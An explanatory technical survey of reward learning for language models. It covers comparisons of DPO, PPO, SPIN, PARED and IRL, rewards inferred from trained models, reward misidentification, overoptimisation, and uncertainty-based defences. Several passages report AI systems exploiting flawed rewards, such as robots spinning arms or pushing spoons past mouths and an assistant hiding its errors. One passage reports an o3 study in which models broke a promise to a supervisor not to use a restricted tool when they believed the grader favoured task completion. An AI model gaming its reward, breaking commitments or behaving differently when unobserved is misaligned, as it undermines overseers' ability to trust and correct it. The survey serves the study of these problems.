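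On full-sized tasks, from dialogue to programming competitions, Xu and colleagues found that PPO beat DPO every time. In a dialogue test, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. The opposite result in the DPO paper may come partly from tuning, since Xu and colleagues found that PPO did best with large batches, normalised advantages and a reference policy that slowly follows the trained one. Zeng and colleagues suggest repeating DPO with comparisons of the model's latest answers, which brings back some of the work that DPO avoids.

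A policy from DPO can also be a poor source of rewards. Zeng and colleagues trained one model with DPO and an ordinary reward model on the same comparisons, then tested both on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences. The ordinary reward model picked the better answer 71.2% of the time, while the reward computed from the DPO policy did so 51.2% of the time, barely above chance. The proof that the two forms are equivalent concerns what a policy can represent and doesn't establish how well a network will generalise to answers that raters never compared.

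### One likelihood for both kinds of data

Supervised fine-tuning chooses the policy that makes the demonstrated answers most probable. Zeng and colleagues describe IRL for language models as the same maximisation with a constraint. The policy has to be the best one, under the KL penalty, for some reward function r:

maximise the average of log π_r(y | x) over the demonstrations, where π_r maximises the average of r(x, y′) − λ log(π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)).

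This looks expensive, because each change to r requires a new round of reinforcement learning. The formula for the best policy turns it into something easier to handle. Multiplying the log-probability of a demonstrated answer by λ gives

λ log π_r(y | x) = r(x, y) − λ log N(x) + λ log π_ref(y | x).

The last term doesn't depend on r. The middle term is the highest score that any policy can reach, and subtracting a maximum over policies is the same as minimising over policies with the signs reversed. The problem becomes

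maximise over r, minimise over π: the average of r over the demonstrations − the average of r over π's own answers + λ × the KL divergence of π from π_ref.

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the reward so that demonstrations score higher than the model's current answers, and the second adjusts the model to earn more of that reward while staying close to the reference policy. Abbeel and Ng's 2004 algorithm for driving worked in much the same way.

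The difference in scores could grow without limit, so in practice engineers pass it through the logistic loss. The reward step is then the same as reward-model training in RLHF, with the demonstration as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. No rater has compared the two answers, and the method simply assumes that the expert's is better. This assumption becomes less safe as the model improves.

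The constraint may not achieve anything. If r can be any function, then every policy that gives nonzero probability to the same answers as π_ref is optimal for some reward, namely λ log(π/π_ref). IRL and supervised fine-tuning then have the same solutions. Any advantage of IRL over fine-tuning has to come from restricting the set of rewards, or from how the two kinds of training behave with limited data and imperfect optimisation.

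Zeng and colleagues argue that there is such an advantage. A model that imitates token by token may make a small mistake and then have to continue from text that no demonstrator would have written. In the worst case, the loss in performance from such mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task. A reward can still guide the model from there. But they cite a recent result that imitation doesn't deteriorate on long tasks if the training loss is minimised exactly. Training a neural network never achieves this, and they know of no study of how much the remaining error matters.

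Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) removes the separate reward function from this method, as DPO does from RLHF. In each round, the model answers the demonstrators' prompts, and training then applies the DPO loss with the demonstration as the preferred answer, the model's own answer as the rejected one and the previous round's model as π_ref. Zeng and colleagues compared SPIN with IRL on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The scores are from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions.

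| Training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 6.16 | 3.29 |
| IRL with a separate reward model | 6.33 | 6.60 |

The starting model scored 5.37. SPIN gained almost as much as IRL in its first round, then fell below the starting score, which is consistent with the worry about methods that don't check which outputs gain probability. However, the comparison used only one model and one dataset, and a language model wrote the demonstrations.

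### The reference policy in the comparison

Zeng and colleagues also derive RLHF as the case of IRL with two options. A demonstrator chooses among all possible answers according to π_r. If we leave her only two of them and keep the odds the same, she picks A over B with probability

π_ref(A) exp(r(A)/λ) / (π_ref(A) exp(r(A)/λ) + π_ref(B) exp(r(B)/λ)).

The formula is the Bradley–Terry model only when λ = 1 and π_ref gives A and B the same probability, so that π_ref cancels. Li, Zeng and colleagues state the same condition, that the reference distribution is uniform, in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024). The model of human choice that Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020 had no reference policy, so the problem didn't arise.

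In the example, the best policy produces X 52.9% of the time and Y 29.2% of the time, so among demonstrations that are one or the other, 64% are X. Raters with the same rewards and a β of 1 prefer X to Y 73% of the time. The log-odds of X over Y are 1 in the raters' choices, which matches the reward gap, but 1 + log(0.2/0.3), or 0.59, in the demonstrations, because the reference policy favours Y. An engineer who fits both datasets with the Bradley–Terry formula will wrongly conclude that writers care less about the difference between X and Y than raters do.

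Correcting for this is easy once we know π_ref, but it isn't clear what π_ref should be for a person. The formula describes a writer who would produce each answer as often as the reference model does if she had no preferences, and who is penalized for departing from these habits. That may be a fair description of somebody with limited time to think, an interpretation Zeng and colleagues mention among others. But π_ref would then have to describe the writer's own habits, not those of the language model used as the reference policy in training.

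The choice of reference policy also determines how much of the demonstrators' behavior the reward has to account for. Suppose engineers first fine-tune a model until it reproduces the demonstrators' answers exactly, then use it as π_ref to infer a reward from the same demonstrations. The ratio π/π_ref is 1 for every answer, so the inferred reward is constant. The demonstrators' preferences are already in the reference policy, and the reward contains only what fine-tuning failed to capture.

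### What demonstrations add in practice

The cheapest way to use IRL on a language model is to change the loss of supervised fine-tuning. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived such a loss from a method called inverse soft Q-learning. For each demonstrated token a in the text s, it is

−log π(a | s) + κ × (V(s) + log π(a | s) − γV(s′))²,

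where s′ is the text with the token added and κ is an adjustable weight (they write λ). Without the second part, this is ordinary fine-tuning. The expression in brackets is the token's reward according to the formula of Cao and colleagues, with β = 1, so the penalty favours explanations in which the demonstrated tokens have small rewards.

The values V come from the language model itself. The model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change the probabilities, so ordinary fine-tuning leaves the constant at each token arbitrary. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat the scores as Q-values, which makes V the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. The penalty then links the constants from one token to the next.

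They tested this on T5 models with up to 3 billion parameters and on a version of Google's PaLM 2, in tasks that included summarising news, translating into German and solving school mathematics problems. Accuracy was slightly higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and the answers were more varied. On the smallest sets of news summaries, continued training made the ordinary models worse but not the models with the penalty. An update took 4% longer for the smallest T5 model, 44% longer for the middle one and 31% longer for the largest.

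The rewards that Wulfmeier and colleagues extracted correlated to some extent with the quality of the output. For summaries of Reddit posts, their rank correlation with a standard measure of overlap with a human summary was 0.64, and for translation it was 0.43 with a similar measure. For mathematics, the correlation with getting the right answer was only 0.17, perhaps because the score depends only on the last few tokens. Rewards computed in the same way from models trained with ordinary fine-tuning had correlations close to zero. To get consistent results on all the tasks, Wulfmeier and colleagues had to add some of the model's own answers to the training data. This made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. They suggest that a model has little chance to learn how to recover from a mistake because it can't take back a token it has written.

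Joint training is more complex. Li and colleagues add a weighted log-likelihood of the demonstrations to the log-likelihood of the comparisons, and fit one reward function by maximising the sum while training the policy on that reward. Setting the weight to zero gives ordinary RLHF. They expected the greatest benefit where one kind of data is scarce or poor, since a reward model with few comparisons can still learn from written demonstrations. They also acknowledge that demonstrations alone provide little information about the limits of acceptable behaviour, because demonstrators rarely go near them.

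On RewardBench, Zeng and colleagues found that adding demonstrations raised the reward model's accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. The whole gain came from reasoning questions, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 76.8%, and from a very small improvement on safety. Accuracy on difficult chat questions fell by about one point. GPT-4 had labelled the comparisons and a language model had written the demonstrations, so the experiment didn't test how well human demonstrations and human comparisons combine.

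### A small reward that people can read

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricted the reward much further. Its method, PARED, describes each answer by eight numbers: scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, the length, and the proportions of several topics. A simple classifier learns to tell demonstrations from the model's own answers using these numbers, their squares and their products. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration. Reinforcement learning trains the model on that reward, and the classifier is refitted to the model's new answers as the model changes.

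The demonstrations were GPT-5.1's answers to questions from adults or children. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from them, and another language model judged its answers against those of the original Qwen. The table shows how often the trained model won, excluding ties.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% |
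| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% | – |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% | – |

Learning eight-number summaries of the demonstrations worked better than copying them when there were few, and worked best as an addition to copying when there were many. The DPO models used demonstrations as preferred answers and the model's own answers as rejected ones, much like a round of SPIN. Their result is close to PARED's, with overlapping confidence intervals. In the last row, simply raising the two scores made the fine-tuned model worse, so the demonstrations had supplied some information about how much of each quality to aim for.

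That didn't hold with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, where fine-tuning followed by PARED won 61.8% of the time and maximising the two scores directly won 75.9%. The scores came from a larger Gemma model, so PARED also draws on judgements that aren't in the demonstrations.

A readable reward makes some faults easy to find. When Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier only once, it learned that longer answers look more like demonstrations. The fine-tuned model's answers grew from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532, and its win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting the classifier kept the length near 648 tokens. Removing length from the features also worked, and gave a win rate of about 84% with or without refitting.

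A reward learned in this way may not measure quality, because the classifier learns what distinguishes the expert's answers from the model's, and some of that is style. The classifier separated the two sources well, but when Wiliński and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 answers from one model, the chosen answer beat a random one only 58.2% of the time. They think this was partly because the 16 answers were so alike.

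The methods differ a good deal in what they require.

| Method | Learns from | New answers during training | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations | No | None |
| Inverse soft Q-learning | Demonstrations | Optional | Slightly slower updates |
| DPO | Comparisons | No | Reference policy |
| SPIN | Demonstrations | Yes, each round | Previous round's model |
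| RLHF with PPO | Comparisons, then prompts alone | Yes | Reference policy, reward model and a network that estimates values |
| Joint training | Both | Yes | Reference policy and a reward model refitted along with the policy |
| PARED | Demonstrations | Yes | Reference policy, small classifier and a model that scores answers |

Generating answers uses the most compute. For the T5 models that Wulfmeier and colleagues timed, it took longer than the update itself. Zeng and colleagues note that demonstrations usually cost more to collect than comparisons. In most of these experiments, a stronger language model supplied the demonstrations. That made them cheap, but those experiments don't show how well the methods would handle the slips and habits of human writers.

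### Inferring the reward of a trained model

Researchers can also apply IRL to a trained model to find out what its training has taught it to pursue. Wiliński and colleagues describe an earlier study by Joselowitz and colleagues that recovered rewards from models after RLHF and then used them to train other models. That method returned a single reward function. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead used a Bayesian method to show how many different rewards would fit the model's behaviour.

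The researchers worked with models whose training reward they knew. They used RLHF to make language models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then gave each original model and its detoxified version the same prompts, and treated the detoxified model's continuation as the preferred one in each pair. They modelled the reward to be inferred as a weighted sum of features taken from the model's representation of the text. They used a Bradley–Terry likelihood and a prior centred on zero to get a probability distribution over the weights, which they updated in five rounds, each with new pairs.

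The inferred reward clearly separated toxic from non-toxic text, with an average gap of 1.3 standard deviations for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.8 for the 8-billion-parameter one. In a similar experiment, a reward inferred for helpfulness picked the right answer in only about 73% of pairs, and the larger model hardly improved on this.

As a stronger check, Bou and colleagues used the inferred reward to detoxify the original model again. With the reward from the second round or later, toxicity fell about as much as it had with the real classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model scored well by writing broken, evasive fragments. That reward had looked usable when tested on predicting which of two answers came from which model. This is good evidence that an audit should include more than that test.

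Other parts of the evidence are weaker than they look. The distribution over weights became much narrower from round to round, and Bou and colleagues take this as a sign that the ambiguity was shrinking. But a narrow distribution only means that few weighted sums of these particular features fit the data. It doesn't rule out rewards that use other features or combine them differently. Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. Much of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because the variance of a weighted sum with uncertain weights grows with the square of the features, whatever the model has learned.

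A more basic limit is that a good fit can't show that the model "has" the reward in any sense beyond behaving as if it did. If an auditor has both models and can read off their probabilities, the equation at the start of this section directly gives a reward, λ log(π/π_ref), up to a constant for each prompt. This works for any trained model, including one that has only imitated text and never received a reward. The reward fits perfectly every time, much as a reward for doing whatever the person does fits every person in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem.

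Even the values depend on what the auditor assumes. For the policy that produces X, Y and Z with probabilities of 0.529, 0.292 and 0.179, she finds gaps of 1 between X and Y and between Y and Z if she uses the correct reference policy and λ = 1. If the original model is unavailable and she assumes a uniform one, she finds gaps of 0.59 and 0.49. Assuming that λ was 0.5 instead of 1 halves the gaps in either case. The equation also assumes that training reached the best policy, but engineers usually stop well before that.

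A simple reward is more informative than the exact one because its predictions can turn out wrong. When a weighted sum of fixed features predicts a model's answers to prompts of a new kind, the auditor has found a regularity in the model's behaviour that she didn't put there. The detoxification test of Bou and colleagues provides some evidence of such a regularity, since a reward that had merely memorised the pairs would have been little use for training. But the test shows only that the inferred reward can do the classifier's job on similar prompts. Two rewards can agree on all of those prompts and still disagree about, say, a doctor's blunt description of a disease. An auditor of a commercial model also has no known classifier to check the inferred reward against.

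## Up to 2026: what happens when a misidentified reward is optimised

Bou and colleagues' first inferred reward looked usable on a test of prediction but failed when used for training. A held-out test draws its comparisons from the same source as the data the reward was learned from, so it measures how often the reward ranks ordinary outputs correctly. Training instead searches for the outputs with the highest scores, and an output can score highly because it is good or because the reward overrates it. If the reward badly overrates one output in a thousand, the test result will barely change, but a strong optimiser may well find that output.

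### Robots trained on accurate rewards

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) call a reward misidentified if it passes such a test but leads to bad behaviour when optimised. They studied three simulated robot tasks: touching a target with the end of the robot's arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To get a range of good and bad attempts, they took an expert policy and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. A program then compared the attempts by their true reward, so the labels contained no human error. For each task, a neural network learned a reward from 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on this learned reward and another on the true one.

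| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward earned by the policy trained on the learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward earned by the policy trained on the true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
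| Success rate, trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate, trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

We can't blame the training algorithm for these failures, because in all three tasks the policies trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the policies that could do the task.

In most of the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it forwards brought it closer. The network learned to reward forward movement instead of closeness, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, so the arm received a large learned reward by spinning faster than in any of the examples. The same network had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test.

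Tien and colleagues then looked for conditions that make this worse. In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort of the movement, so joint angles and speeds are distractors. Removing them from the network's input greatly improved the policy, which did worse the more of them the researchers left in. Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading feature there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the network needs.

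A simulated rater who followed the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 mislabelled fewer than 3% of pairs, but the reward learned from these labels led to a far worse policy than the reward learned from perfect labels did, even though it was at least as accurate on held-out comparisons. Noise of this kind is useful in Skalse and colleagues' theorems, but they assume unlimited data, which would include comparisons with a spinning arm.

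The reward network's input also has to include what the rater cares about. In one version of the feeding task, the learned reward led to success in 97.3% of attempts when the network could observe the food, and in 4% when it couldn't. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information mattered only for learning the reward.

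A larger network didn't reliably help. In one case, its learned reward was closer to the true one than a smaller network's on the training examples (a distance of 0.21 rather than 0.23, on a scale from 0 to 1), but further away on the behaviour of the trained policies (0.71 rather than 0.60). More data did help in a simpler task, making a simulated cheetah run, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. There, 7,140 comparisons were enough to learn a roughly correct reward.

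### How low the error would have to be

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proved that a low enough average error on the training distribution guarantees low regret, provided the data cover every option. But for any fixed level of error, however low, some realistic data distributions allow a reward with that error to lead to a very bad policy. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy.

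Suppose there are a thousand equally common answers, the best worth 1 and the worst 0. An optimiser can choose the worst only if the errors on these two answers add up to at least 1, which makes the average error at least 0.001. A smaller average error therefore rules this out. With a million answers, the average error would have to be below 0.000001. A chatbot can write far more answers than that, so the guarantee is of little use for language models.

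The second part of the theorem concerns the worst case, in which the error falls on the option where it does the most harm. This case is more likely to matter than it sounds, because optimisation favours overrated options.

### From a small error to a large one

The harm from an error in the learned reward depends on how strongly that reward is optimised. Suppose a chatbot can give answer A, with a true quality of 0.9, or answer B, with a true quality of 0.5. B has a feature, such as a confident tone, that impresses raters but is worth nothing to users. The learned reward is 0.6 × quality + 0.4 × feature, where the feature is 0 for A and 1 for B, so A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.70.

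If the reference policy gives each answer half the time, its average quality is 0.70. The best policy under the KL penalty multiplies the odds of B by exp(0.16/λ). At λ = 1, B's share rises to 54% and the average quality falls to 0.68. At λ = 0.1, B's share is 83% and the average quality is 0.57. Both cases use the same reward, but the second optimises it more strongly.

This reward ranks the only pair in the wrong order, so a test would easily expose it. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with the same weights, 0.6 and 0.4, that is harder to catch.

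| Answer | Share before training | True quality | Spurious feature | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This reward correctly ranks about 92% of pairs of different answers drawn from the reference policy, because the third answer rarely appears. Yet Gans shows that the average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4 as λ approaches zero. The same formula gives the values in between.

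| λ | Share of the third answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 2% | 0.557 | 0.753 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, training mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which is a real improvement. Once the second answer has almost disappeared, the learned reward can rise further only if the third replaces the first. An engineer who watches only the learned reward sees it rise from each row of the table to the next.

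Gans also derives the general rule. Training multiplies the probability of each level of true quality q by exp(0.6q/λ) and by the average of exp(0.4s/λ) over answers of that quality, where s is the spurious feature. When λ is small, the answers with the highest s dominate this average, even if they are very rare.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its labels. When they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they chose the best of n sampled answers, the gain in the large model's score closely followed the formula d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b depend on the reward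 model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data generally allowed a greater gain.

The true score in that experiment came from a model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead used mathematics problems, whose final answers anyone can check. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against four reward models. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 66.9% of the problems in the main test.

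| Reward model | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| GoalRM, trained to represent progress towards a goal | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| InfoRM, which limits how much information the reward can use | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| CausalRM, Yang and colleagues' own method | 70.1% | 74.0% |

InfoRM was less than two points behind the standard model at predicting preferences, but the policy trained on it lost almost 19 points. InfoRM's predicted reward and the proportion of correct answers diverged sharply during training. On problems from other sources, InfoRM was half a point less accurate than the standard model, but its policy solved 49.9% of the problems, compared with 83.1% for the standard model's policy.

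### Whether rewards from demonstrations are safer

A demonstration provides evidence about the options the demonstrator didn't choose. If a demonstrator could have spun the robot's arm but never did, maximum-entropy IRL treats that as evidence that spinning has lower reward. Comparisons between attempts provide no such evidence if none of the attempts involve spinning.

The way IRL algorithms learn a reward also helps. If the current reward favours moving the spoon behind the person's head, a policy trained on it will do that more often than the demonstrators did, and the next update will lower the reward for it. This has much the same effect as asking raters to judge the policy's latest behaviour, which stopped Ibarz and colleagues' agents from exploiting loopholes.

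The protection lasts only as long as someone keeps refitting the reward, as the overlong answers in Wiliński and colleagues' experiment showed. Some of the frozen rewards that new agents exploited in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments also came from runs with demonstrations. So IRL has the same fault if someone trains a new agent on the finished reward.

Using the reward in a new setting is riskier still. Suppose a mechanical stop prevents the spoon from passing the mouth during the demonstrations. Optimising a reward for forward movement would then reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, so refitting would not correct it. A robot without the stop would push the spoon past the mouth if it optimised the same reward. Skalse and colleagues' transfer theorem shows that such failures are possible however much data we have.

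Staying close to the demonstrator protects us in two cases. In the first, the learner matches the demonstrator's features in the same environment, so Abbeel and Ng's guarantee applies if the features include everything that matters.

The second case is a policy that makes no output much more likely than the reference policy does. If it makes no output more than c times as likely as the reference policy does, the reward's average error on its outputs is at most c times the average error on the reference policy's outputs. For rewards between 0 and 1, c is at most exp(1/λ) for the best policy under the KL penalty. At λ = 1 this limit is about 2.7, so an average error of 0.01 can grow to at most 0.027. At λ = 0.1 the limit is about 22,000, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

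Both kinds of protection also limit improvement. They suit cases where the demonstrator is already good enough, but engineers use RLHF largely to get better answers than the reference policy gives.

### A wrong reward and a wrong aim

A misidentified reward can favour pleasing the rater over serving the user, as in Lang and colleagues' example of the assistant that hid its errors. Reinforcement learning can also go wrong with a perfect reward, as Tien and colleagues point out, so a correct reward doesn't guarantee that the trained model will pursue the intended aim. In one example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a game level, and it learned to run right. Both aims earned full reward in training, so the reward couldn't determine which one the agent would learn.

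A language model might similarly learn either to do what its developers want or to do whatever it believes its grader, the process that scores its outputs, will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two look the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. Any difference in how the copies then behave shows whether the model follows its developers or its grader. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise this as a test.

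They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds it needs the tool to complete the task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
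|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The tendency also grew in tests of coding style, such as whether to use a for-loop, though its strength varied across them. When the documents described a disagreement between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little during training, so the increase was mostly specific to the grader.

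*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a companion article, describes checks on the method. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests had a gap of 86 percentage points in favour of the grader, compared with 33 for the original. The article also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can cheat from habit, for example by always skipping difficult tests, without any belief about a grader, while a reward-seeking model may behave well if it thinks good behaviour will score well.

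The documents describe an automatic grader, so the results don't show that rewards learned from human comparisons have the same effect. They also don't show how released models behave after safety training. In the early version of the experiment, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its original level. Højmark and colleagues suspect this happened because the documents made honesty more prominent.

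Still, the two faults need different remedies. A better reward would stop training from favouring hidden errors, but even a perfect reward would give the highest score to a model that tries to do what its grader wants. That model could behave differently once it believed that nobody was grading, or that the grader wanted something else.

### Penalties for moving away

The most common defence against a wrong reward is the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues explain that without it, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, however, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. At a given distance from the starting policy, the true score was no better with the penalty than without it.

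The KL penalty also depends on how unusual an answer is, not on how bad it is. If the reference policy gives a certain kind of answer with probability p, the penalty for giving that kind every time is at least λ log(1/p). With λ at 0.1, the minimum penalty is 1.4 for a kind that appears once in a million answers, but only 0.23 for flattery that already appears in one answer in ten. The penalty is therefore better at preventing rare exploits than at stopping a common fault from becoming more frequent.

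Tien and colleagues tried a different penalty, which discouraged the agent from moving away from the data used to train the reward. They estimated the distance with a second neural network, but the agent learned to exploit that network too, so performance became even worse.

If objectives are likely to change, Gans recommends leaving the model broad and selecting among its answers afterwards. A company can then change what it selects for without retraining the model. This doesn't help if the selection uses the same wrong reward. In Gans's three-answer example, a set of 50 samples has a 64% chance of including the third answer, and selecting by the learned reward picks that answer whenever it appears.

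### Caution where reward models disagree

Engineers can also train several reward models and lower the score of any answer on which they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed in June 2026 that three common ways of doing this are cases or approximations of one formula:

cautious reward = −λ log(average of exp(−r/λ)),

where the average is over the reward models' scores r (they write β for λ). They derive it by imagining an adversary who can make low scores more likely but pays for departing from the models' actual distribution. When λ is very large, the formula gives the average score, and as λ approaches zero, it gives the lowest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2λ.

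Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2, and the other two give it 0.

| Rule | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Full formula | 1.18 | 0.16 |
| Average minus variance/2λ | 1.24 | −1.96 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 0.1, the variance rule gives a score well below all ten models' scores. Hahami and colleagues point out this weakness but still recommend the rule as a default for small groups of models, because so few scores are not enough to estimate the shape of the distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% for five models.

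They also show that a standard Bayesian argument gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertain answers score higher. Measuring uncertainty therefore makes a system cautious only if an engineer chooses to penalise uncertain answers, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did when they had their robot plan for the worst plausible reward.

The paper contains no experiments. It reports that cautious rules reduced overoptimisation in earlier experiments, but that the models in a group can share failures. It also reports that taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than averaging when the group was small or its models were too similar.

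### Bayesian and causal reward models

A Bayesian reward model can express uncertainty without an ensemble of models. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) calculate the reward as a sum of features, none of which can count negatively, and start from the assumption that most features matter little. With 40,000 comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter model, their method predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences, compared with 68.8% for a standard reward model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a test set built so that the worse answers were longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.488 for the standard model and 0.123 for theirs.

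The evidence about trained chatbots is weaker. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote them. On average they preferred the chatbot trained on the new reward in 51% of pairs and the original chatbot in 31%. But a chatbot trained on a standard reward model might also have beaten the original, so this comparison doesn't show how much the new method contributed.

Uncertainty about the reward can also guide which questions people are asked. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studied agents that carry a glass of water through a grid. The water ripples when an agent moves and settles when it stops. If the agents in the data usually stop only at the goal, a reward model can learn to reward still water instead of reaching the goal. The proposed method used a Bayesian network to choose which attempt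 a person should rank next, then placed each attempt in a single ordered list. In a version with lava to avoid, this method had an average return of 17.7, compared with 8.7 for ordinary comparisons, mostly because fewer runs learned the wrong feature. The evidence is weak because each method had only five runs, and two other ways of choosing questions often did no better than ordinary comparisons.

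Yang and colleagues' causal method is designed to separate quality from irrelevant features inside the reward model. It splits the model's representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from the first part only. A second network is trained to predict the rater's choice from the other part, and training removes from that part whatever makes the prediction possible. The researchers tested the method by adding the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. On test pairs where the phrase was no longer a clue, the standard model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points and the causal model's by 1.7. The accuracy of InfoRM, which only limits information, fell by 4.0 points. The causal model also limits information, so this may account for much of its improvement.

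The method's training cannot guarantee everything its name suggests. A feature that raters wrongly like still predicts their choices, so the second network's training pushes it out of the "irrelevant" part. The comparisons contain no sign that liking the feature is a mistake, so it can remain in the part that determines the reward.

### A bias that every rater shares

Uncertainty methods have a similar blind spot. Suppose each reward model's score for an answer is

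true quality + shared bias + the model's own error.

The disagreement between the models reflects only the last term. It can be large when the data leave a question open, such as whether a spinning arm is good, because the models may then generalise differently. But models with the same architecture and the same data may all generalise in the same way, so the disagreement can be small even then.

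If every rater prefers a confident tone, all the models learn to reward it. Ten models that learned the reward in the first example would all give the confident answer 0.70 and the better one 0.54. The variance between models would be zero, so the average, the lowest score and the full formula would all rank the confident answer higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would make the models agree even more closely.

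Hahami and colleagues stress that a model's uncertainty has to be well calibrated, and suggest training on raters' confidence as well as their choices. This would help distinguish close calls from clear ones, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that raters share, because they can all be confident in the same wrong answer.

Finding such a bias requires evidence that doesn't depend on the raters' impressions. Test pairs in which the worse answer is longer can expose a preference for length, but someone has to suspect length first. In mathematics, checking the final answers exposed InfoRM's failure without anyone having to guess its cause. For medical or legal advice, the nearest equivalent is having an expert check the claims, which costs far more than asking a rater which answer looks better.
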